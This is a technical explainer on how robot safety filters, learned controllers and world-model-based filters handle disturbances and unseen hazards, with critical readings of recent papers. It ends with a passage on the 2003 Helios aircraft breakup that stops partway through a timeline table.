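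Suppose the wind can change by at most r newtons per second. In the worst case, it swings from 2 newtons to the right to 2 newtons to the left in 4/r seconds, while the motor applies full torque to the right. Solving the equation for z with this changing wind gives the furthest safe lean into the wind as

0.30 − r/(20p) × (1 − e^(−4p/r))

where p is √10 per second, the rate at which the stick falls.

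| Fastest change in the wind (newtons per second) | Furthest safe lean into a 2-newton wind (size of z) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 0.10 |

The estimate is worth a great deal when the wind changes slowly and nothing when it can change instantly.

Most robots have no such formula, so van Wijk and colleagues have the filter simulate the fallback. Before it accepts a command, the filter predicts where the fallback would take the robot over the next few seconds if the disturbance stayed at its estimated value. The predicted path must avoid failure throughout and end in a small backup set, where the fallback can keep the robot safe against any disturbance within the bound. The filter adds a margin to this test to allow for prediction errors and applies the barrier condition to the result.

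The margin comes from two numbers that the designer must supply: D, the largest possible disturbance, and r, its fastest possible rate of change. If the observer starts with an estimate of zero, its error after t seconds is at most

D e^(−λt) + (r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

The first part fades as the observer gathers data, which leaves r/λ. A prediction s seconds ahead must also allow for a further change of up to r × s. The proof assumes that the robot measures its state perfectly, so it gives no reason to avoid a very large λ. On a real robot, the noise in the earlier table would be a reason to avoid one.

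Van Wijk and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a vehicle that could accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit. Its task program kept driving it towards a line it must not cross, while a slowly varying disturbance of up to 0.08 units acted on it. A filter that ignored the disturbance let the vehicle cross the line. One that always assumed the worst disturbance kept the vehicle safe but slow. The new filter also kept it safe and allowed higher speeds. In this test r = 0.016, so an observer with λ = 5 would eventually have an error of at most 0.0032, or 4% of the worst disturbance.

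### When the wind changes faster than assumed

A sudden gust exceeds the assumed maximum rate of change, r, even if its strength stays within D. Suppose the pendulum's filter is designed for wind that changes by at most 1 newton per second, with λ = 5. The estimate could be wrong by 0.2 newtons, so the filter lets the stick lean into the 2-newton wind to about −0.27. If the stick is at −0.25 when the wind dies away within a tenth of a second, the motor can't save it, even if it applies full torque immediately. For a drop that fast, the stick can lean only to about −0.21 and still be saved.

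The wind never exceeded 2 newtons. A filter that assumed the worst from the start would have kept the stick within 0.10 of upright and survived the lull. By using the estimate, the designer replaced an assumption about the wind's strength with one about its steadiness, and gained room for the stick to move. In the design of van Wijk and colleagues, protection depends on D alone only inside the backup set, which for the pendulum could be the range from −0.10 to 0.10.

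If the designer assumed a faster change, say 20 newtons per second, the possible error with λ = 5 would be 4 newtons. That is the whole difference between the strongest wind to the left and the strongest to the right, so the estimate would contain no usable information. Raising λ to 100 would bring the possible error back to 0.2 newtons, but only if the sensors were accurate enough.

Estimation is more reliable for quantities that stay constant, such as an unknown load or friction. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, assume that the unknown parameters never change and use a separate program to rule out values that contradict the measurements. They treat everything that varies as a disturbance with a fixed bound, and the filter always assumes the worst disturbance within that bound. The guarantee therefore holds during a sudden gust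 if the gust stays within the bound, but the robot gains no extra room from estimating the wind.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) adds a learned disturbance model and an error bound calculated from data to a barrier filter. The model was trained on 300 seconds of earlier flight, and the 38-gram drone then flew in fan wind of 7.6 metres per second. The online version keeps learning from the most recent 7,200 samples, or about 60 seconds of flight, so half a second after a new gust begins, only 60 of those samples come from the gust.

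## Legged and humanoid robots: training on many disturbances

A humanoid robot can't spend half a second gathering data about a shove before it responds, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot or hand touches something. Designers therefore usually train its controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives a score for the result and adjusts the controller to score higher. They vary the simulated conditions to prepare the controller for surprises.

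### Randomly varied simulations

In domain randomisation, a program randomly chooses physical conditions, such as the floor's friction or the robot's weight, before each simulated attempt. The controller doesn't receive these values, so it has to act on its ordinary sensor readings. After many attempts, the program adjusts the controller to raise its average score, then repeats the process. Commands that work on only one kind of floor score badly on the others, so training gradually favours commands that work on most of them.

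Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a controller for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid in this way. Their ranges included the following:

| Condition | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Static friction between robot and ground | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Stiffness and damping of the joint control | 75% to 125% of normal |
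| Delay before a command takes effect | 0.01 to 0.04 s |
| Error in each joint-angle reading | up to 0.1 radians |
| Push on the torso | 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 to 0.2 s |

Domain randomisation improves a controller's average performance over conditions drawn from these ranges, whereas the pendulum's robust filter had to cope with every wind within its bound, including the worst. If a robot falls only when four independent conditions are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, it falls in 1 attempt in 10,000. Preventing that fall would raise the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training will barely change the controller to prevent it.

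Training also doesn't guarantee safety against disturbances outside the ranges used in training. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) make this criticism even of some methods that learn a safety certificate along with the controller. Their safety filter uses the robot's recent motion to estimate a bound on disturbances. They tested it on a real quadruped, but it prevents collisions, not falls.

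### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training deliberately searches for disturbances that the controller handles badly, using an opponent network like the one Oh and colleagues used to learn their barrier function. The basic method has no barrier function or filter and only trains a controller to withstand the opponent's pushes. The opponent receives a reward whenever the controller scores badly, and the two improve by training against each other. A controller can learn to resist one opponent but remain weak against others, so a later version trains it against several.

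An early comparison gave little support to the idea. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) tested four controllers, two of them trained against opponents, on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The simulator, safe-control-gym, can add disturbances to the forces on the pole, the motor commands or the sensor readings. Each score was an average over 25 runs from the same starting position.

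Random noise in the forces reduced every controller's score gradually. A steady force that began near the start of the run did far more harm, and scores collapsed once a controller could no longer keep the pole up. This is probably because random noise mostly cancels itself out. If the force changes independently at every step with a standard deviation of 1 newton, its average over 25 steps is typically only 0.2 newtons, while a steady force of 1 newton still averages 1 newton. The controllers could withstand stronger forces if they lasted only two steps.

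The adversarially trained controllers were not clearly better against outside forces. One of them did best against random errors in the motor commands, but the most robust controller overall had trained without an opponent. Some of the scores could be misleading because Glossop averaged the penalty over the length of each run, so a controller that dropped the pole quickly could score better than one that balanced it unsteadily for longer.

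Glossop also added random noise during training, which brought little or no improvement, and longer training with noise made the results worse. But she didn't train with steady forces or sudden shoves, so her result isn't evidence against training with pushes, as humanoid designers do.

### How far a push moves a humanoid

The pendulum's condition for recovery depended on z, its lean plus its angular speed divided by √10. Humanoid designers use nearly the same quantity, called the capture point, which is the place where a robot would have to step to come to rest:

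capture point = position of the centre of mass + velocity × √(height/g)

The position is measured along the ground, the height is the centre of mass's height, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum 1 metre long, the capture point is z metres from the pivot. A humanoid can recover without stepping while the capture point stays under its feet. If the capture point moves further out, the robot has to step, swing its upper body or hold on to something.

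If a 35-kilogram robot, the weight of the smaller Unitree G1, has its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground, a 100-newton push lasting a tenth of a second gives it a speed of 0.29 metres per second and moves its capture point about 8 centimetres. A 300-newton push of the same duration moves the capture point 23 centimetres. If the feet extend 10 centimetres in the direction of the push, the robot can absorb the weaker push without stepping but has to step after the stronger one.

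Poddar and colleagues built the capture point into the training score. They also gave it to a network, used only during training, that estimates how well each attempt is going. When they removed both uses of the capture point and the gradual increase in difficulty, the simulated robot never learned to get off the ground. Because they removed all three at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

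### Recovery in simulation

The trained controller got upright in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials, in an average of 5 seconds. The robot started in poses such as squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying on its back, so the figure measures how often it could stand up, not its chance of surviving a push. In most of the failures, the robot got stuck in a position from which it couldn't rise in time.

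Poddar and colleagues pushed the robot in separate simulations. It used its ankles against pushes of up to 100 newtons, its hips against pushes of up to 200, and steps against pushes of up to 300. At 300 newtons or more, it braced itself with its hands before returning to standing. They don't give a success rate for these reactions.

They do give success rates from MuJoCo, a second simulator with a stricter model of contact, which they think is closer to real hardware. Without pushes, the robot recovered from every starting pose. With a push of 200 newtons, well within the training range, recovery from standing and squatting was only somewhere above 50%. From sitting or lying down, it fell below 25% once the push exceeded 100 newtons. Pushes high on the body did more harm than pushes lower down. The robot and controller were unchanged, so changing the simulator was enough to expose weaknesses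 that the training had not removed.

In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) trained a simulated G1 on pushes of 50 to 200 newtons and then tested it on pushes of up to 300 newtons. A trial counted as a recovery only if the robot never tilted more than 45 degrees and was standing steadily within 10 seconds.

| Push (newtons) | Recoveries on an open floor |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 150 | 85% |
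| 200 | 79% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 300 | 68% |

The controller recovered in about two thirds of trials beyond its training range, but it had already begun to fail within that range. The limit of the training conditions therefore did not mark the limit of safe operation.

Force alone is also a poor measure of how hard a push is, because the effect depends on how long the push lasts. Liu describes each training push as lasting one control step, or 0.02 seconds, and each test push as lasting 0.1 seconds. If both figures are right, the strongest training push delivered 4 newton-seconds and the weakest test push delivered 5.

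Some of Liu's other results are harder to accept. The robot recovered from every push in a room with walls, although it had trained only on an open floor. Liu credits a part of the network that learned which surfaces to brace against, but the reward for useful contact was active only in training with walls or clutter, which this robot did not have. The success rate was still 100% with a wall 1.4 metres away, which is out of arm's reach for a robot 1.27 metres tall.

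In another test, a heavier upper body reduced the success rate from 93.5% to 75.5%. When the test also included a slippery floor and a delay, the rate was 99%. Liu suggests that several changes together make it easier for the network to recognise the new conditions. That is possible, but a robot should not normally balance better with all three changes than with none. Another team would need to repeat the test.

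### Recovery on hardware

Liu leaves tests on a real robot to future work. Poddar and colleagues transferred their controller to a real H1-2 without retuning it, and the robot stood up in all 10 trials. In 3 of them, its joints began to vibrate rapidly afterwards and the team intervened. The robot also kept its balance when people pushed it by hand, but the researchers report no forces or success rate. The real trials support the claim that the robot can get up, but are much weaker evidence of how hard a push it can take.

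### A learning controller with a safeguard

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let a controller continue to learn on a real four-legged robot while a second controller protects the robot. The learning controller, called the student, is a neural network. The second, called the teacher, is calculated from the robot's equations of motion and is used only for safety. A program called the trigger selects which one controls the robot.

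The safety limits in the experiment allowed the body's height to differ from its target by up to 12 centimetres and its forward speed by up to 0.6 metres per second. The student is in charge only within a smaller region. If this region is 30% of the full range, it ends at a height error of 3.6 centimetres. When the robot reaches that edge, control changes hands as follows:

1. The teacher takes the latest sensor readings and updates its equations of motion.
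2. It sets a new target closer to normal, at 30% of the present error, or about 1.1 centimetres.
3. It calculates how strongly to correct each part of the robot's motion, and applies the corrections.
4. Once the robot is back inside the smaller region, the student takes over again.

The space between the two regions gives the teacher time to act. The teacher's calculation took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 150 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The robot takes readings every 33 milliseconds, so the slower computer would miss several before each calculation finished.

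The student also learns from recordings of the teacher's corrections. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more of these corrections the program includes in the training. In one test, Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off after 20 sessions of 15 seconds each, and by then the student could keep the robot safe without the teacher.

They compared this arrangement with a controller from their earlier work, which combines learned commands with commands calculated from physics. Although that controller had trained in simulation with random friction and delays, it failed to stay within the safety limits on the real robot. *Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Safety Guarantee* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2023) states that the controller's safety proof assumes a limit on a term that includes the errors in the model, so the proof did not rule out this failure. The comparison was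 also hard for the older controller because it had trained to walk at 0.6 metres per second, and the researchers told the real robot to walk at 0.35.

In a simulated landscape with rough ground and ice, the new arrangement completed the course and four rival methods failed. The teacher, a calculated controller, also completed it without the student, in 55.5 seconds, so it was enough for safety in this test. Adding the learning-based student cut the time to 45.3 seconds and energy use by 19%.

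### The teacher's own assumption

The teacher's guarantee assumes that the mismatch between its equations and the robot's real motion stays within a bound. Mao and colleagues' proof also requires design settings that make the teacher's calculation valid at the point where the teacher takes over, and that keep the error remaining after its corrections small enough for the robot to return to the student's region.

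The theorem doesn't cover the real robot experiment with the settings as printed, because they don't meet both of its conditions. The paper gives the size of the student's region as 0.6 of the full limits in one place and 0.3 in another. With 0.6, the teacher takes over at a distance of 0.42 from its target, but its calculation is valid only up to 0.30. With 0.3, the teacher takes over close enough to the target, but the remaining error could reach 0.77 on the proof's scale, where it has to be below 0.49. A misprint may explain this, and the mismatch doesn't change how the robot behaved.

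Mao and colleagues expect real conditions to exceed the bound sometimes, so the teacher checks it while running. It compares the predicted state with the measured one, as the quadrotor above the fan did. If the mismatch is too large, the teacher adds a command to cancel it instead of retreating, much as a drone cancels the estimated wind. This assumes that the mismatch hardly changes between two readings. A kick can start and end between readings, and the motors may not be strong enough to cancel it.

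### Whether the surprises were unknown unknowns

Mao and colleagues say that their robot can tolerate "unknown unknowns", and they tested it with five disturbances that the student had never encountered. They dropped a payload of about 1.8 kilograms on its back, kicked it, pushed it from the side and injected random errors into the student's commands. The fifth disturbance was a real fault in the robot's computing platform that delayed or blocked commands. The robot stayed safe in three combinations of these disturbances. The evidence is a video rather than a success rate over repeated trials.

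The student had not encountered these hazards before, so they are a fair test of whether it needs prior experience of a disturbance to handle it. The teacher doesn't need to recognise a kick either, because it responds to an abnormal height or speed whatever the cause. The same response may therefore work against hazards that nobody has listed.

The experimenters, however, knew about the kick and the payload and chose their severity. They drew the injected errors from a probability distribution with a randomly changing shape but fixed limits. Mao and colleagues justify the limits by arguing that no probabilistic method can handle unbounded events such as earthquakes. In the terms used for the pendulum, they tested disturbances with an unknown pattern but a known bound. The computing fault comes closest to a real unknown because the researchers did not know its cause.

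All five hazards also either moved the robot or disturbed its commands. None of them produced normal height and speed readings while the robot was in trouble. The trigger depends on those readings, so it would have missed such a hazard and left the student in control.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can stop safely when somebody presses the emergency button and cuts its power, but a balancing robot falls over. If the pendulum loses power in still air while standing at a lean of 0.05 radians (3 degrees), z reaches 0.20 after 0.44 seconds. After that, even full torque from its 4-newton-metre motor can't stop it from falling.

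A humanoid therefore needs power to stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a fallback controller that brings the robot to a steady standing pose. A robot that has one foot in the air or its arms around an object may still fall or hit something on the way to that pose, so they trained a program to estimate, from the robot's current state, the probability that the stop would succeed.

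They had a G1 pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and put it down. They recorded the real robot's states during this task and copied them into a simulator. From each selected state, the simulator ran the fallback and recorded whether the robot reached the standing pose without a fall or collision. A neural network then learned to predict the result. To save time, they simulated the fallback more often in the parts of the task where the network's earlier predictions had been wrong.

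On five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail and 70.0% of those from which it would succeed. If 350 of 1,000 states were unsafe, about the same share as in the training data, the network would detect 329 of them, miss 21, and raise 195 false alarms. A stricter threshold detects more unsafe states but raises more false alarms. In simulation, the strictest setting detected 99.4% of the unsafe states but also flagged 38% of the safe ones.

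Sun and colleagues claim too much when they argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability level. That figure comes from simulation, and accuracy on the real robot was 94.1%. Even the predictions from the real runs were checked against simulated stops, so the test shows how well the network predicts the simulator. The monitor had not yet triggered any stops on the robot.

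The unsafe states in this task were also mostly collisions rather than falls. Typically, the robot's legs stayed still and its upper body hit something as it moved to the standing pose. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so the predicted risk rose when the robot picked up or put down the object.

Falls mattered more when the researchers increased the floor's friction in simulation. The feet could no longer slip slightly during a sudden stop, and the robot tipped over them. The share of unsafe states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. Changes in joint damping or motor response made almost no difference. A robot that moves from a smooth floor to a rubber mat could therefore have a less reliable emergency stop, even if its joints and motors work normally.

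### Falling with less harm

When neither stepping nor stopping can prevent a fall, the controller can still influence how the robot lands. A 35-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground has about 240 joules of energy to lose before it lies flat. Crouching to lower the centre of mass to 0.4 metres reduces this to about 140 joules. Using the arms and knees to slow the descent also helps, because halving the landing speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

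Poddar and colleagues trained their humanoid to fall in this way. The score included a penalty proportional to the square of the robot's downward speed, and a simulated attempt ended if the torso hit the ground too hard. Once the robot stood up, the simulator knocked it over again, so that training covered falling as well as getting up. The trained robot lands on its hands, elbows and knees and then uses them to get up.

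These measures mainly protect the robot. The training score contains no term for a person nearby, and a controller that extends the robot's arm to soften a fall could hit somebody. The simplest way to protect people is to keep them further away than the robot can reach as it falls, allowing for any steps it takes to regain its balance.

ISO is preparing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill a gap in the existing standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The Serbian standards catalogue, in ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, records a working draft in June 2025. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the European version to January 2026. In mid-2026, ISO listed the document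 as a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change.

The draft's scope covers industrial robots that rely on active control to stay upright, whether they have legs, wheels or something else. It excludes hazards related to extreme climates and freezers, so the standard would not address a humanoid slipping on ice in a cold store. The scope statement also sets no limit on how often a robot may fall or how hard it may land. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, presents loss of balance as a new problem for designers of safety systems.

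## Robots that learn their model from camera images: hazards the camera cannot show

Engineers chose the pendulum's two state variables and the Segway's three by hand. A robot arm that pulls a block out of a tower is harder to describe, because the outcome depends on the position, weight and friction of every block. Some researchers therefore let the robot learn its own state variables from camera images. A safety filter that uses these learned variables can react to a hazard only if the images show it and the variables capture it.

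### Compressing images into a state

A latent world model is a set of neural networks that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after a command. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses images with 49,152 colour values and a latent state of 544 numbers for a simulated car.

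An encoder computes the latent state from the newest image and the previous prediction. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and a command. A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and a classifier trained on labelled recordings predicts whether the latent state represents a failure, such as a fallen tower. Training adjusts the networks until the reconstructed images resemble the real ones and the predicted latent states match those the encoder computes from later images. The latent state carries information forward, so it can include things that no single image shows, such as speed.

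Training a model to reconstruct camera images doesn't ensure that its latent state keeps information about every hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a robot's own sensors measure its position and speed, but an obstacle appears only in the image, so a filter can respond to it only if the encoder keeps that information in the latent state. The paper compares filters on three kinds of latent state, each calibrated to accept the same share of hazardous actions. The filter with a separate 20-number latent state, trained only on safety labels, refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. In those two, almost every safe action fell into the same group of similar latent states as a hazardous one.

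### A safety filter inside the learned model

With 544 variables, the quadrotor's grid calculation is impossible, so reinforcement learning approximates the value function, or safety score, instead. For a latent state z, the score is

V(z) = the smaller of f(z) and the best V that any command can reach at the next step

where f(z) is the classifier's score, which is negative for a failure. The program starts from a recorded moment, uses the world model to predict up to 20 or 30 steps ahead, and adjusts V and the fallback to fit. During operation, the filter checks V at the latent state that the next command should produce, and the fallback takes over if the score is too low.

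Unlike the quadrotor's calculation, this one does not include an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation, so the calculation does not account for somebody bumping the table.

The filter also gives two situations with the same latent state the same score and the same fallback command. If the robot can avoid failure in one but not the other, the score must be wrong for one of them. Training the filter further can't correct this, because the latent state lacks the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

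### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also make bad predictions about situations missing from its training data. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a car had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed it entering one of them. In the model's predictions of a path into that region, the car vanished and reappeared in a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would treat the region as harmless.

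Seo and colleagues added a novelty detector, which measures how far a situation is from the training data. They trained five or ten small networks, each with different random starting values, to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where they had less training data.

Their measure of disagreement ignores noise that all the networks expect. Suppose two networks predict a single number with the same spread, and their predictions are d standard deviations apart. The disagreement is then

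ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4))

This is zero if the predictions coincide, regardless of their spread. It is 0.12 when they are one standard deviation apart, 0.38 when they are two apart, and never more than 0.69.

Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a method that derives error rates from recordings kept out of training. For each of the 30 such recordings of the block tower, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below, then set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these levels. There is then at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new recording of the same kind will stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the detector will catch, because nobody had examples of those to calibrate with.

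The filter then treats disagreement above the threshold as a failure, even if the classifier scores the latent state as safe. Because V accounts for future states, the fallback also steers away from states that would unavoidably lead to unfamiliar predictions.

The detector has to examine the step from one latent state to the next, because the simulated car's latent state looked ordinary after the car reappeared in a safe place. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter built with a detector that examined only the latent state classified states with a balanced accuracy of 77% (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states). The filter based on disagreement reached 94%.

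If even the fallback's next step is unfamiliar, the robot halts and asks for help. In the block-tower task, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table, but not for a humanoid in mid-step.

### Results with a car and with blocks

Seo and colleagues compared their filter with an otherwise similar one that had no novelty detector.

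| Test | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 181 difficult starts: stayed safe | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated car, about 10,000 starts: stayed safe | 98% | 97% |
| Simulated block removal, 1,000 starts: failed | 30% | 20% |
| Simulated block removal, 1,000 starts: ran out of time | 1% | 8% |
| Real block tower, 50 replayed runs: tower collapsed | 82% | 8% |

The car's training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. With 500 random drives instead, both filters classified states with 97% accuracy. With no random drives, the filter with the novelty detector reached 84%, while the filter without it did no better than guessing. Novelty detection helped most when the recordings contained few failures.

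In the simulated block task, an arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of runs with no filter and in about one run in five with the new filter. The new filter intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter without the detector. Using a cruder measure that didn't separate disagreement from expected noise reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but 28% of those runs ran out of time.

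The real arm played Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and puts it on top. Its world model had learned from 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues tested each filter by replaying the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and letting the filter intervene. The difference between the filters was large, but the test counted only collapses, so a filter that froze the arm would have scored perfectly. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm remotely could still tilt and extract blocks with the filter running.

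### Predictions that agree and are wrong

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar situation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. Its world model had learned from 1,500 drives without the zone. Disagreement among the networks stayed low everywhere because they had all learned the normal speed and made the same mistake. The car hit an obstacle both with Seo and colleagues' filter and with the other existing filters compared.

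Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image, much as the quadrotor compares predicted with measured acceleration. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction and evaluates the command by the lowest V within that radius. If errors exceed the radius too often, the radius grows, up to a limit set from earlier recordings. The errors rose in the slippery zone, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

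The method's guarantee covers how often errors exceed the radius over a whole run, but not whether they do at any particular moment. It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration recordings, and a slippery zone absent from those recordings would violate that assumption. The check worked in the simulation because the extra speed moved the car visibly away from its predicted position.

### Wax on a hot plate

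Heat can build up without changing the image. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hot plate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. An ordinary colour camera shows the wax melting but doesn't measure its temperature, so the researchers used an infrared camera to label the recordings. They counted a recording as a failure once the wax's average infrared brightness passed 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

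The filter with only the colour camera lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. It generally intervened in time, at an average brightness of 0.59, although the timing varied widely. The fallback then usually left the pan where it was, because the world model had wrongly learned that lifting the pan led to failure. A filter with both cameras consistently lifted the pan just before the wax overheated.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues helps to explain the mistake. They put a small vehicle on a hot patch and drew the colour images so that burns appeared only after the vehicle left. With colour images alone, the filter kept the vehicle on the patch. Its classifier could recognise overheating only in images of vehicles that had already left, so staying there avoided every image that looked like a failure. With infrared images as well, the filter drove the vehicle off before it overheated.

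Accuracy scores can hide such a gap. In the simulation, a classifier using single colour images was right 86% of the time, but the images removed only about 18% of the uncertainty about whether the vehicle had overheated, compared with about 91% for infrared images. With the real pan, about 90% of the test states were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have been right about 90% of the time.

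### Why novelty detection misses the heat

A novelty detector can flag a strange scene, as the halted Jenga robot showed. But if a pan of cool wax and an overheating one produce the same images after the same commands, any detector that uses only those images and commands must give both pans the same novelty score. If the scene is common in the training data, that score is low, and a threshold strict enough to flag the hot pan would flag the cool one too.

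Kim and colleagues didn't test a novelty detector on the wax, but this conclusion follows because the inputs are identical. More colour images would only make the scene more familiar. Comparing predictions with later images wouldn't help either until the heat changed something visible, such as the surface of the wax, and by then the wax might already be too hot.

The temperature is a sensing gap, like the tilt of the pendulum's table. An infrared camera could measure it in time, but the robot would have one only if a designer had thought of heat as a hazard.

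### Infrared images used only in training

Kim and colleagues also tried using the infrared camera only during training. The encoder received just the colour images, but the decoder had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. The latent state therefore had to include an estimate of the wax's temperature, which the model could base on the sequence of images and commands. For example, a pan that has spent a long time over the plate is probably hotter than one that has just arrived.

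With this training, the colour-only filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't detect when lifting was necessary, so its timing varied and it often intervened early. According to the published results, the original colour-only model wrongly classified about 15% of safe states as overheated. Infrared training reduced this to about 9%, and using the infrared camera during operation reduced it to 0.1%.

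Twenty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also depends on the heating pattern in the recordings. If somebody set the plate hotter than in training, the wax could overheat sooner than the model predicted, and the colour images might not show the error in time.

A designer can also make the filter more cautious. In another task, Kim and colleagues had a robot handle an opaque bottle, and the camera couldn't show whether there was rice inside. They compared a filter that used only the camera with one that also used a touch sensor, which provided some of the missing information. They used 50 recordings to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept at most 12% of the movements that cause a spill, provided new runs resembled the recordings. With touch, the filter accepted movements with a predicted spill probability below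 24%. With the camera alone, the limit had to be 2%.

If the images gave no clue whether a bottle contained rice, the filter would treat full and empty bottles alike. If it stopped 88% of the movements that spill rice from a full bottle, it would also stop 88% of the same movements with an empty one.

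## Aircraft accidents: turbulence outside the model and obstacles outside the sensors

Aircraft have crashed because of missing sensor information and wrong assumptions about turbulence, with far worse results than when a robot spills rice because its camera can't see into a bottle. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying. NASA appoints boards to investigate its own losses, as it did when the Helios Prototype broke up over the Pacific in June 2003.

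### Helios: new weights on an old wing

Helios was a remotely piloted flying wing with electric propellers and a 75-metre wingspan. AeroVironment built and operated it for NASA. In 2001 it climbed to 29.5 kilometres on solar power, a world record for sustained horizontal flight by a winged aircraft. NASA then wanted it to fly through the night at about 15 kilometres, with a hydrogen fuel cell supplying power after dark.

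*Investigation of the Helios Prototype Aircraft Mishap* (Noll, Brown and colleagues, 2004) traces the accident to decisions made years before the flight. NASA had planned two aircraft, one for altitude and one for endurance, but a budget cut in 1999 left money for only one. The next plan was to hang two rechargeable fuel-cell pods a third of the way out along each wing. The fuel cells were unreliable, so in December 2001 NASA and AeroVironment switched to a simpler system that used up hydrogen from tanks. It put a 236-kilogram pod at the centre of the aircraft and a 75-kilogram tank near each wingtip.

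The total weight rose from 719 to 1,052 kilograms. The earlier aircraft had spread its weight along the whole wing, so each part mostly lifted its own weight. The new one concentrated much of its weight at three points on the same flexible structure.

### A limit that the engineers knew about

The wing curved upwards in flight, and on the first long flight with the fuel cell, on 7 June 2003, its tips rose by 3 to 5 metres on average. Earlier analysis had predicted this shape well. It had also predicted that the aircraft would become unstable, with its nose swinging up and down, if the tips rose by more than about 9 metres.

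The engineers knew roughly where safe flight ended. They accepted the risk because no earlier flight and no calculation had shown the tips staying that high. The analysis did not predict how strongly turbulence would bend the new aircraft, or how fast the swinging would grow. The flight on 7 June didn't reveal either problem, because it took place in some of the smoothest air of any solar flight from the base on Kauai, Hawaii. Noll and colleagues think that flight may have given the team false confidence.

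After the accident, investigators worked out why the wing stayed bent. When a gust raised the tips, the autopilot reduced lift by turning up the elevators, which are movable flaps along the wing's rear edge. The elevators on the outer 12 metres of each wing did not move, so the centre lost more lift than the tips. The tips also twisted as they rose, which gave them more lift. Both effects helped keep the wing bent after the gust had passed.

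The investigators compared the two versions of Helios in a simulated gust that sank at 0.15 metres per second at the centre of the wing and rose at the same speed at the tips. The gust shifted noticeably more lift towards the tips on the 2003 aircraft than on the other version. Helios was very unlikely to meet a gust of exactly this shape, but the calculation shows that even slow air movements could change how lift was distributed along the wing.

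The curved wing was also harder to steady. Its resistance to changes in pitch grew fivefold over the range of shapes it took during the flight, while the aerodynamic forces that could correct its pitch grew much more slowly. Once the tips rose past 9 metres, two parts of the autopilot's response largely cancelled each other out.

### Thirty minutes over the Pacific

On 26 June the weather forecaster called the conditions a "very marginal GO". An instrument near the runway measured small-scale vertical air movements of up to 0.8 metres per second. This was the highest value the team's meteorologist had seen for a takeoff, but below the limit of 1.0. Helios took off at 10:06.

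| Time | Event | Nearest wing-strain reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | Helios has just taken off | 80%, equal to the highest ever seen |
| 10:22 to 10:24 | The tips twice rise by about 9 metres and the nose swings, then the aircraft recovers | 103% |
| 10:35:12 | The pilot increases the airspeed by 0.3 m/s to flatten the wing | 115% (41 seconds later) |
| 10:36:03 | The airspeed is swinging by 3 m/s either way | 122% |
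| 10:36:23 | The pilot starts an emergency procedure | |
| 10:36:28 | The front edge of the right wing breaks | 137% |

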